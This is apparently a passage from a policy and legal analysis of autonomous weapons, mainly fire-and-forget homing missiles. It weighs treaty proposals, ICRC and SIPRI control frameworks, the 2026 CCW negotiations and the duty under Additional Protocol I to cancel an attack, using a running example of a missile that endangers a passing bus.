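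The groups wanted the eventual treaty to go further. In another statement, Human Rights Watch asked for explicit bans on weapons that target people and weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) urged states to keep everything in the draft on meaningful human control as the basis for binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate such rules. The November conference did not grant that mandate. More than 100 states favoured a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), and Stop Killer Robots complained that the agreed mandate offers no clear path to one.

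A treaty based on these demands would cover many existing homing missiles but probably would not ban them. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that detect a target and apply force to it because of sensor inputs, "rather than an immediate human command". Missiles that lock on after launch and BONUS submunitions fit that definition. The Javelin is a less clear case, because the soldier fires only after the seeker has locked on to the vehicle he chose.

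The bans are narrower. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* would prohibit weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, weapons whose mission could change without human approval, and weapons that target people. A homing missile flies for a known time and searches a limited area for a vehicle. Whether attacking an occupied vehicle counts as targeting people would depend on how the ban is worded. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat occupied vehicles like people in their rules.

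The demand that a human be able to deactivate or neutralise a weapon is the one most likely to affect homing missiles. If it applies to each missile in flight, a missile without a data link does not meet it unless some other device can disarm the missile. If it applies to the weapon system as a whole, a crew that can switch off its launcher may meet it. The wording Docherty endorsed allows either reading, so negotiators would have to choose.

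Stop Killer Robots' *FAQ Treaty Elements* (2020) tries to reassure owners of existing weapons that the treaty's broad scope is not meant to restrict them, and gives Iron Dome and Phalanx as examples. Those systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions, and give a human a chance to override them. A missile fired at a carrier on a public road may have the tight limits, but it has none of the other features. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* offers a better argument for sparing it, attributing the difference between older and newer autonomous weapons to limits on their types, duration, area and surroundings. But those limits apply before launch and do not help anyone stop an attack.

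### Ban, exempt or restrict fire-and-forget missiles?

Fire-and-forget missiles are the hardest case for this view. Taken literally, ICRAC's condition on aborting attacks would rule out all of them, even a Javelin that a soldier has locked on to the right tank. The main writers who hold this view don't demand that. At the end of the May 2014 meeting, ICRAC (2014) asked states to consider banning weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, with a possible allowance for purely defensive ones. That leaves open whether a missile's seeker "selects" its target. Six months later Sharkey, speaking for ICRAC (2014), admitted that sorting weapons by their level of human control was "not going to be an easy road". Gubrud thought nobody could plausibly propose banning every weapon that his definition covers. He would ban those that search for targets, such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship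 Missile, or at least limit their numbers and capabilities.

#### Exemption

Amoroso and Tamburrini exempt most fire-and-forget missiles by placing them at L1, because a person picked the target before launch. They treat a salvo fired at a specific line of enemy tanks the same way, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They agree with Scharre and Horowitz on both points but disagree about missiles that search a "kill box", an area the operator marks out, because they think the weapon then makes the targeting decision. They call this a borderline case but would still refuse it an exception. The missile in the running example is between these cases, because the crew chose one carrier but the seeker has to find it.

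Exempting fire-and-forget missiles is hard to reconcile with the proponents' reason for human control. They want a person to act as a safeguard when a weapon fails, but nobody can do that once such a missile is in flight, however carefully someone chose its target. If the exemption stands, their view requires only that a person choose the target, or be able to cancel the attack when the weapon chooses it.

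Flight time is a better basis for an exemption. Suppose a bus passes the target every ten minutes and, as in the earlier calculation, it takes five seconds to see the bus, decide and turn the missile away. A cancel option can save the passengers only if the bus arrives at least five seconds before the missile. The chance of that is the flight time in seconds, minus five, divided by 600.

| Flight time | Chance that a bus arrives in time for someone to cancel |
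|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.8% |
| 100 seconds | 16% |
| 4.5 minutes | 44% |

A cancel option would do little for a missile that flies for ten seconds, but it could matter a great deal for the one in the running example or for a HARM at full range. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow for this distinction, since they would accept full autonomy if its time and area were so limited that the targeting decision clearly remained with the operator. A Geneva Academy briefing on autonomous weapons calls for "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, or at least frequent, periodic control, though even periodic control would do little in a ten-second flight.

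#### Restriction

The other option is to allow such missiles only where there are no civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini would relax their default in such places, but only to L3, which a missile that searches by itself would still not meet. In another statement to the 2014 meeting, ICRAC (2014) rejected the premise, saying that "There are no unoccupied spaces", only places where civilians are less likely. It cited the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. That is a good reason not to treat the sea or the desert as empty, but a weaker reason to reject the restriction, because a lower chance of meeting civilians still means fewer deaths.

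Britain's experience with the Brimstone anti-tank missile shows that armed forces can accept such a restriction. The first version could only search for targets by itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that a person could guide with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that even the weapon's users doubted that its autonomous mode was acceptable. The episode supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law and the ones in Afghanistan were written for a single campaign. The later Brimstone kept the autonomous mode and added laser guidance.

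A treaty could impose a similar limit, and Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a precedent. The protocol on incendiary weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits dropping them from the air on a military objective inside a concentration of civilians. An equivalent rule for missiles that lock on after launch would keep them out of towns. The rule would not have protected the bus in the running example, because nobody was near the carrier when the commander gave the order.

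## The view that a cancel option is one control among several

People who hold the third view ask which limits together make the danger to civilians small enough, and they count the power to stop a weapon in flight as one of those limits. For example, a rule that kept missiles out of towns would not have protected the bus, but a longer look down the road before launch might have.

The framework behind this view came out of a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from the fact that an autonomous weapon strikes in response to its surroundings, so its user does not choose or know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. They propose three types of control:

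- Controls on the weapon restrict the kinds of target it may attack, its task, how long and over what area it operates, and its effects. They also include ways to deactivate it and fail-safe mechanisms.
- Controls on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

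A cancel option belongs to two of these groups, because engineers have to build a link into the missile and a person has to use it. Boulanin and colleagues judge the whole combination of controls by whether the user is reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them as the law requires. A weapon that flies for ten seconds over empty desert might meet that test without a link, while one used over a crowded road could fail it even with a link.

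Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, which the British campaign group circulated to delegates in Geneva, gives a sharper version of the starting point, that once the human decision is over, sensor processing determines exactly which object the weapon strikes, and when and where. How much the user knows about these varies a great deal between weapons. The commander in the running example knows the time of impact to within a few seconds and the place to within the seeker's search area, but can't be sure which object the missile will hit. Someone who launches a Harpy to look for radars for several hours knows much less about all three.

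Before launch, limits on time, area and target type reduce uncertainty about how an attack will turn out. A cancel option does not, and it helps only if someone sees how the attack is going while there is still time to stop it. Article 36 welcomed deactivation as one way of limiting the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, but warned delegates against treating it as a solution in itself.

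### What other limits can do for the bus

The drone in the running example was watching the junction but not the road that led to it. Suppose the warhead endangers anyone within 100 metres. A bus moving at 15 metres a second can enter that circle before impact if, at launch, its distance from the junction in metres is less than

15 × flight time in seconds + 100

The distance to search is 250 metres for a ten-second flight, 1.6 kilometres for the 100-second flight in the example, and more than 4 kilometres for a HARM at full range. The bus was 1.5 kilometres away, so a drone operator who searched 1.6 kilometres of every road into the junction just before launch would have found it, and the commander could have waited. Each second between the search and the launch adds 15 metres to the distance.

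This check gives much of the protection against hitting through traffic that a cancel option would, and it needs no link to the missile. It is easier when the flight is short, because there is less road to search, but firing from 3 kilometres may bring the crew within range of enemy weapons. The check also misses people who are inside a house beside the carrier and come out during the flight.

A smaller search area reduces the danger that the seeker homes on the bus by mistake. With a bus every ten minutes, a circle of 1 square kilometre contains a bus about one-eighth of the time. A circle of 0.07 square kilometres is only 300 metres across, and a bus crosses it in 20 seconds, so it contains a bus about one-thirtieth of the time. However, the missile also misses more targets. A carrier that drives off at 10 metres a second leaves the smaller circle in 15 seconds, and the missile then finds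 nothing. If the missile destroys itself safely, the crew has wasted it but killed nobody. If the carrier stays where it is, a small search area does not protect a bus that stops next to it.

Limits on the type of target make it less likely that the target's legal status will change during the flight. The ICRC distinguishes military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships, from objects that become military objectives because of how someone uses them. A bus full of soldiers could be carrying civilians after the next stop. A personnel carrier remains a military vehicle, so the commander's judgement about it is likely to stay correct for a 100-second flight. That judgement may still be wrong if the vehicle is an ambulance built on the same hull, or become wrong if the crew surrenders.

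Controls on the environment are the most effective if the crew can apply them. An army can fence off its own air-defence battery, but a missile crew can't close a road that the enemy holds. The crew could wait until civilians are unlikely to be travelling, such as during a night curfew, but the carrier may have left by then.

Supporters want several controls because each will sometimes fail. The figures below are invented and concern a bus on its way to the junction. The search of the road misses the bus one time in ten, the seeker accepts a bus as a match one time in five, and a crew with a link fails to turn the missile away soon enough half the time. The middle column assumes the carrier has driven off and the bus is the only vehicle in the search area. The right-hand column assumes the missile hits the carrier.

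| Controls in use | Chance that the missile hits the bus by mistake | Chance that the blast beside the carrier catches the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Road search, strict target profile and link | 1% | 5% |
| No link | 2% | 10% |
| No road search | 10% | 50% |
| Profile that accepts any vehicle | 5% | 5% |

On these figures, losing the link doubles the danger and skipping the search multiplies it by ten. Different figures would rank the controls differently, so the table is better evidence for using several controls than for any particular order. The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent, but smoke that hides the bus from the drone before launch may still hide it afterwards, in which case neither the search nor the link would be useful to the crew.

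### What the ICRC asks for

The ICRC published its position paper on autonomous weapons in October 2025 and revised it that December. Its main demand is that users judge, before activating a weapon, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike and wherever in the weapon's area it happens, at any time while the weapon is active. The ICRC softens this by asking users to allow for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, but it gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

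In an ICRC illustration close to the running example, a user carries out an indiscriminate attack by activating an autonomous weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in its area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A missile that might home on a bus, fired at a road with a regular bus service, would seem to fit that description. On this reasoning, a link would not make the launch lawful, because the attack would be unlawful from the start.

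It is uncertain whether the missile counts as an autonomous weapon, because the ICRC excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target a person has already defined. The commander defined one carrier, but the missile had only a position and a target profile at launch, and its seeker could not distinguish that carrier from another of the same type. Sensor-fused munitions are a clearer case because the ICRC lists them as autonomous.

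For autonomous weapons in general, the ICRC wants a treaty with two bans: one on weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and one on weapons that target people. For the rest, it wants a combination of restrictions:

- only military objectives by nature as targets;
- limits on duration and area;
- limits on scale, including the number of attacks the weapon can carry out;
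- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, "to the maximum extent feasible".

The feasibility qualification applies only to supervision. Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective way of destroying or neutralising itself. The ICRC therefore requires a cancel option only where one is feasible. It is stricter about civilians. Under its proposal, an army could not use an autonomous weapon on a road full of buses, even with an excellent link, but could use one without a link in an empty desert.

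Much depends on who decides what is feasible, and when. A crew cannot supervise a missile in flight if it has no data link, but including one was probably practicable when the missile was designed, since the much older Tomahawk Block IV has one. If feasibility were judged only at the time of use, a manufacturer could escape the requirement by leaving out the link. The ICRC largely avoids this problem by applying its restrictions to development as well as use. It also argues that the duty to take precautions may require a commander to choose a weapon that allows human intervention over one that does not, if both are available.

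The ICRC's case for self-destruction as a fallback draws on the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, which requires certain mines to become harmless when their users lose control of them. A mine may stay dangerous for years after the fighting has moved on, so a mechanism that disables it removes most of the danger. A homing missile is dangerous for only a minute or two. Self-destruction prevents it from becoming a dud or wandering off, but a timer would not stop it from hitting the wrong target, because it would strike long before the timer ran out.

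BONUS, for example, could meet every restriction on the list, provided no civilians are near the target. Its gunners can program it with types of armoured vehicle. Its search lasts only a few seconds, too short for anyone to supervise usefully, but the submunitions destroy themselves if they find nothing. The CBU-97 would have more trouble meeting the restrictions because its target profile includes lorries. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

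The restriction on civilian presence is also the one most open to objection. A commander who cannot use a homing missile near a busy road might turn to unguided shells, which in the earlier comparison were far more dangerous to most people near the junction. Existing law would still require him to choose the available weapon that best avoids civilian harm, but a treaty would have ruled out the missile. Civilians would gain from the restriction if he had a laser-guided bomb or a missile that a person steers to the target, but they could lose by it if he had only the shells. The ICRC's best reply is that most users of autonomous weapons already keep them away from civilians, so the restriction would largely preserve current practice. That is truer of ships' guns and fixed defences than of weapons fired at vehicles on land.

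By August 2026, governments in Geneva had a draft text on autonomous weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep its detailed measures on human judgement and control. The ICRC proposed two main additions, a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. To explain the second, it gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Neither addition would have strengthened the provision on stopping a weapon. The ICRC evidently thought the draft's most serious omissions concerned what autonomous weapons may attack.

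### How the Geneva text changed

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a "rolling text", a draft that it revised from session to session. Under the early version of July 2024, on which Article 36 commented, states "must", among other things, limit how long, where and on what scale these weapons operate. This included ensuring that a human operator can deactivate them after activation "and/or" that they can destroy or disable themselves.

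The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is similar but more weakly worded. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary, and lists measures through which states "should" ensure it. One measure is to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. That clause no longer mentions the human operator. Other measures would limit types of target, duration, area and the number of attacks, confine the weapon to a defined perimeter, and stop it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

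Because of the "and/or" in the clause on deactivation, a missile without a link would satisfy it with a self-destruct timer, even if a link would have been cheap and easy to fit. The ICRC's version accepts self-destruction only where supervision is not feasible, while the December clause leaves the choice to the state.

The Group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. When Human Rights Watch spoke on 1 September, paragraph 36 of the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. Delegates kept revising the text after that, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new draft dated 3 September.

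Before the Group adopted its report, the chair read out an understanding of the definition of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack, the system still meets the definition.

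By implication, a weapon sent against a formation that its users have identified may fall outside the definition. That is hard to reconcile with a test of capability, because a BONUS shell has the same capabilities whether gunners fire it at a tank column they have observed or at a radar fix with unknown vehicles around it. The missile in the running example raises the same problem, since its commander chose one carrier but its seeker can home on any matching vehicle. If his choice puts the missile outside the definition, nothing in the report about deactivation applies to it.

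### Control at every moment

Another dispute was over how continuous control must be. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use, and that they created no new legal standard. According to the transcript, Türkiye also accepted autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

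Air defence provides the strongest support for Türkiye's reading, because crews may have only seconds to respond. A rule that required control throughout each interception would make the system too slow to defend a town. The SIPRI and ICRC framework can accommodate air defence systems through other controls. These systems attack rockets and missiles, which are military objectives by nature, over a small area, and a crew watches them and can switch them off. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used supervised defences of this kind for years.

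This concession should not extend far beyond air defence. A missile crew firing at a halted carrier usually has minutes to choose when to fire and with which weapon, so the reason for giving up control during an interception does not apply. Another United Nations transcript records that, in the debate on paragraph 36, one delegation argued for keeping the words "human control" because they help to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks the law. That argument applies equally to air defence, but it requires only that a person be answerable for the system, and a supervisor can be answerable without approving each shot.

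### The report of September 2026

The Group adopted its report by consensus. The official date is Friday 4 September, because the chair had stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for meeting a deadline after it has passed. Human Rights Watch puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. It reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version:

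- drops references to design and development;
- refers only to international humanitarian law, where the draft had covered all international law;
- omits ethical considerations;
- omits the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

On this view, losing predictability and reliability would be worse than losing a cancel option. If users must judge every possible strike before launch, they have to know how the seeker will behave.

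It is less certain whether the provision on deactivation survived. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts, although it had asked states to keep it only days before. Presenting the report the following week, the chair said that it still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, along with "relevant measures", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting for the conference in November. Both facts suggest that some version remained. But Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had gone. The measures had also moved, since Türkiye's statement refers to paragraph 36(d) as dealing with mission parameters, whereas the fourth measure in December had been deactivation. None of these accounts quotes the adopted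 clause, so they do not establish whether it survived or whether states kept the words "and/or".

Even a clause that survived would not yet bind anyone. The Group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". It recommended that the November conference consider and endorse those elements and decide by consensus how the Group's work might continue. At the preparatory meeting, Russia maintained that human control is important but that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. If that view prevails, a government could accept the principle of human control and still buy missiles that give operators no way to cancel an attack.

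### The Review Conference and its two-year mandate

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument. CNA reports that before the conference opened in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start such negotiations.

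They did not succeed. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop". On 21 November, it agreed to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention.

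The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons existing law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Most homing missiles would probably be among those states can only regulate, and the wording of the deactivation clause will matter a great deal for them. The phrase "and/or" would allow a self-destruct timer instead of a link on any missile, while the ICRC's wording would require a link wherever one is feasible.

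## What the duty to cancel an attack requires when the weapon cannot be recalled

States that joined Additional Protocol I already have a duty to cancel certain attacks, though negotiators in Geneva may need years to agree on a clause about deactivating weapons. Article 57(2)(b) requires the cancellation or suspension of an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the law gives it special protection, as it does a hospital. The same duty applies if it becomes apparent that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

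The missile crew in the running example learns of the bus with 40 seconds left and cannot turn the missile away. It is unclear whether the duty to cancel still binds the crew at that point, and whether the law required them to avoid ending up in that position.

### The wording of the rule

To cancel an attack is to end it, and to suspend it is to halt it temporarily, so either is possible only while the attack is under way. Armed forces cancel attacks with missiles already in the air, so an attack does not end at launch. Michael Schmitt, a law professor, and Matthew King, an American lieutenant colonel, described this practice in Just Security in 2018. Pilots who "shift cold" steer a guided weapon away from its target after release, usually because civilians or friendly troops have appeared. Schmitt and King regard this as a model case of the precautions that Article 57 requires.

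Lawyers disagree about whether diverting a missile begins a new attack. Schmitt and King treat the diversion and the resulting impact as part of the original attack. They argue that if it were a new attack, a crew that diverted a missile to a place with fewer civilians would be committing a war crime even though it saved lives. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, part of an online legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, objects that the same reasoning would protect a crew that diverted a missile towards more people. It concludes that a diversion can both cancel one attack and begin another. On that view, a state that diverts its missile from a house full of people to an empty car park appears to break the ban on attacking civilian objects.

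Adil Haque, replying to Schmitt and King in Just Security, found a similar conflict under the proportionality rule. A diversion brings no military advantage, so any civilian harm it causes might seem excessive. The wording does create these difficulties, but a law that penalised the crew for choosing the car park would defeat the purpose of Article 57. The sensible solution is to give priority to the duty to cancel, as long as the crew picks the least harmful place the weapon can reach. A crew that can disarm the warhead or steer the weapon to open ground avoids most of the problem.

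Read alone, the phrase "becomes apparent" obliges people to react to what they learn, but not to look. The presence of civilians is also not enough to require cancelling an attack, because the expected harm must be excessive. Harm to two people walking past a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town might not be excessive, but harm to the passengers of a full bus beside one parked personnel carrier probably would be.

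The rule's wording fits less well when the seeker might pick the wrong vehicle. The crew's objective is still the carrier, a military target, so the part about non-military objectives does not clearly apply until the seeker has locked on to a civilian vehicle. The part about excessive harm applies more clearly. Suppose the drone shows that the carrier has driven off and a bus with 30 passengers is entering the search area. If the seeker accepts a bus as a match one time in five, the expected toll is six lives, with no remaining military advantage to weigh against them.

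### Who has to cancel

The planning precautions in Article 57(2)(a) bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it binds. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the drafters dealt separately with the people who launch an attack because the planners' observations might be partly wrong, or the situation might have changed since. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out the precautions. Switzerland entered a reservation to that effect and withdrew it in 2005. The British military manual takes the now prevailing view that responsibility runs from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided he has some discretion over how he carries out the attack.

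The ICRC's 1987 commentary also applies the duty to cancel mainly to those who carry out an attack. Its example is an airman who has orders to fire on troops moving along a road, finds only children on their way to school, and must hold his fire. The airman can see the road and has not yet fired, so the example is little help with a missile that has already been launched.

The treaty limits the duty to verify targets to what is "feasible", but Article 57(2)(b) does not put that limit on the duty to cancel an attack. Later statements of the duty to cancel do. Rule 19 of the ICRC's customary law study, for example, requires each party to a conflict to "do everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. The rule applies to the party as a whole, which can do things that a missile crew cannot, such as buying missiles with data links.

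Britain read the duty to cancel more narrowly when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, stating its understanding that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel. The commander in the running example has the authority but not the practical possibility, so on the British understanding he has no duty to cancel once the missile is in the air. The statement does not deal with a commander who could have kept that possibility open by choosing another weapon.

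The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, as Schmitt and King quote it, lists cancelling an attack in response to new information as an example of a feasible precaution. A 2016 update mentions aircrews that have redirected a munition because of unexpected danger to civilians. The manual does not generally allow subordinates to cancel an attack merely because they disagree with their commander's judgement of proportionality. But they must promptly report new information about expected civilian casualties or, in appropriate circumstances, cancel the attack.

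Experts convened by Harvard University produced a manual on air and missile warfare, published in 2010. It is not binding, but in *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a course for military instructors, Melzer and Boothby explain that its 175 main rules express the experts' consensus on the current law. According to Schmitt and King, most of these experts regarded Article 57's precautions as customary law. Sari finds that the manual agrees with the British one on who must take precautions, so under it too, a person with discretion at the moment of firing would have to take them.

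None of these statements requires anyone to do the impossible. Lawyers who accept all of them can still disagree about whose abilities count and whether to assess those abilities before or after launch.

### If nothing can be done, the duty ends at launch

On the narrowest reading, the crew's duty to cancel ends when the missile leaves the launcher, because the crew can no longer affect it. The British statement is the best authority for this reading. The Protocol's drafters also left artillery lawful, although gunners cannot call back a shell. Schmitt and King seem to accept the same limit when they say that a shift cold avoids cases in which an attacker learns of excessive harm too late to cancel. They treat those cases as regrettable but do not suggest that the attacker has broken the law.

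The strongest objection is that an army could avoid the duty to cancel an attack by buying weapons without data links. The answer is that the army would still have to take every precaution required before launch. This answer is good for a ten-second flight, in which little can change, but weaker for a flight of several minutes, because even a careful commander cannot know before launch what will be on the road when the missile arrives.

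Losing control of one missile ends the duty to cancel only for that missile. "An attack" may consist of several shots, so a crew that planned to fire two missiles can hold back the second when the drone operator reports the bus, even though the first can no longer be recalled.

### The duty continues for anyone who can still act

A broader reading applies the duty to everyone on the attacking side, including people outside the crew. Schmitt and King, who put it most clearly, consider it hard to argue against a duty to divert when someone has authority over the weapon or control of it, judges the harm to civilians to be excessive, and knows of another place to send the weapon where it would endanger far fewer civilians or none. This reading fits the text, which names no particular person, and it explains why an operator with a working link has to act when the bus arrives.

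Its weakness is that there may be no single person who meets all the conditions. A drone operator may see the bus, a commander may have the authority to divert the missile, and a controller at another base may have the link to it. If the conditions are applied to each person separately, all three may escape the duty. Rule 19 avoids that result because it depends on what the party as a whole could feasibly do, and the American manual's duty to report connects the person who sees the danger to the person who can act on it.

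Another problem is that a duty triggered by knowledge may give crews a reason to stay ignorant. Article 57(1) partly solves this by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. According to CCDCOE, this duty applies when an operation is carried out as well as when it is planned, and it becomes stricter as the risk to civilians rises. A crew that could easily have kept a drone over the junction for another 100 seconds, but sent it away, would struggle to show that it had taken constant care.

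This reading fits the text and the practice of diverting missiles better than the other. In the running example, though, both lead to the same result, because nobody on the attacking side can stop the missile.

### The duty reaches back to the choice of weapon

The reading that most affects homing missiles relies on Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing "means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If two missiles would destroy the carrier equally well and only one has a link, the rule may require the commander to fire that one.

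Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) give the best-known version of the argument in *Out of the Loop*, which opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. They hold that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if it can be expected to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, unless the human-controlled weapon would lower the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk. They call this rule the key to the controversy over autonomous weapons. They wrote before such weapons were in general use, but the underlying rule applies to every means of attack. Schmitt is also an author of the article on shift cold, so the two papers are not independent authorities.

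Their test compares expected harm, and a link is only one of the things that affect it, so the test does not give people a general right to intervene. Suppose that a bus passes the junction every ten minutes at 15 metres a second without stopping, and that a large warhead endangers anyone within 100 metres. A bus takes about 13 seconds to cross that circle, so the chance that one is inside at impact is about 2.2%. A link that lets the crew turn the missile away half the time would cut this to 1.1%. A missile with no link and a smaller warhead, dangerous only within 50 metres, would also carry a 1.1% risk. If both can destroy the carrier, the test gives no reason to prefer the missile with the link.

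Opponents can point out that the rule covers a commander's choice among the weapons at hand, not what a government buys. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp's argument that states must develop the means to gather the information Article 57 requires, in proportion to their resources. A similar argument could apply to data links, but it would go well beyond what most states have accepted.

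American doctrine supplies another objection. According to Schmitt and King, the Pentagon's publication on close air support describes aborting after launch as "a procedure of last resort", for rare cases. Planners should not present it to decision-makers as a way to reduce civilian harm. Schmitt and King explain that a late diversion can have unpredictable and dangerous results, and that the crew has very little time to carry it out. These are sound reasons to judge each launch as if nobody could stop the weapon, but a commander can follow the doctrine and still choose the missile with the link, because neither reason favors a weapon that cannot be stopped.

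This reading is therefore persuasive within limits. It leaves Article 57(2)(b) unchanged and applies a neighbouring rule to the decision that made cancelling impossible. A commander who breaks that rule has failed to take a precaution, even if he could not cancel the attack once the missile was in flight.

### Verifying a target that the weapon selects

The duty to verify targets, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), requires people to find things out, whereas the duty to cancel requires them to respond to what they know. If verification has to continue after launch, an attacker can't rely on the fact that nothing had "become apparent". Sari argues that it must continue when a weapon selects the individual target.

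He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one examined in the other steps. He bases the last step, which he calls individuation, on the treaty's reference to "the objectives to be attacked", on earlier drafts and on court decisions. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher or a lorry.

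A person who chooses one particular target can complete verification before launch. When the weapon is to find its own target, there is no particular object to confirm at launch, so verification cannot be complete. The verification that remains varies with the weapon. With a Harpy, people decide in advance that certain enemy radars are lawful targets and set the level of certainty that a match requires. Because the radar signal defines the class of target, Sari considers the munition's signal matching a fairly direct application of the human decision.

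He contrasts this with a hypothetical weapon that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. The weapon is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with trained image recognition. It must use learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, choose between several matches and track the chosen vehicle until impact, so more of the verification depends on the machine.

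The same reasoning applies to proportionality, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target before knowing which target it is. Sari describes three ways for users to comply:

- The weapon sends what it detects to a person, who makes the assessment, at the cost of slowing the attack.
- The weapon makes the assessment itself, which nearly everyone considers beyond current technology.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which severely limits its usefulness.

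Sari concludes that people have to do the verifying where that is feasible and they would do it more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. Where involving them would slow the attack until the military advantage almost vanished, he finds nothing in the article to prevent a sufficiently reliable machine from doing all the verifying. Jensen's reading of the precautions leads to a similar conclusion.

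This conflicts with the ICRC's position that users must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. Sari objects that if only people can make legal assessments, and they cannot identify the target in advance, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC itself does not claim. The ICRC has a better answer than he allows, because if everything in the search area that the weapon could match to its target profile is a lawful target, as with a tank column under observation, the users have in effect verified whichever object it picks.

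The missile in the running example is harder to classify. Sari treats an anti-radar missile fired at a known radar as only carrying out a person's selection, because its seeker just improves its accuracy. The missile fired at the carrier looks the same at launch, which would mean verification ended then. But if the carrier drives off, the seeker may find another vehicle, and nobody will have confirmed that it is the one the commander approved. If the target can move while the missile is in flight, then on Sari's own account of individuation, verification seems unfinished until the seeker has locked on to the right vehicle.

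### Four versions of the missile attack

The three readings give different results when the facts of the running example change slightly. In each version below, the commander had good reason to fire, and a bus reaches the carrier at the moment of impact. The table covers only how each reading applies to the bus.

| | Duty ends at launch if the crew can do nothing | Duty continues for anyone who can act | Duty reaches back to the choice of weapon |
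|---|---|---|---|
| **No link exists** | No breach | No breach, unless another unit could stop the missile | Breach only if a better weapon was available |
| **The link works but nobody watches** | Crew still bound, but it knew nothing | Possible breach if anyone on the attacking side knew | Possible breach, because the crew wasted the link |
| **The link is jammed** | Duty ends when the link fails | Same, unless there is another way to reach the missile | Breach if the crew expected jamming and had a better option |
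| **A recallable weapon was passed over** | No breach | No breach | Breach, unless there was a good reason |

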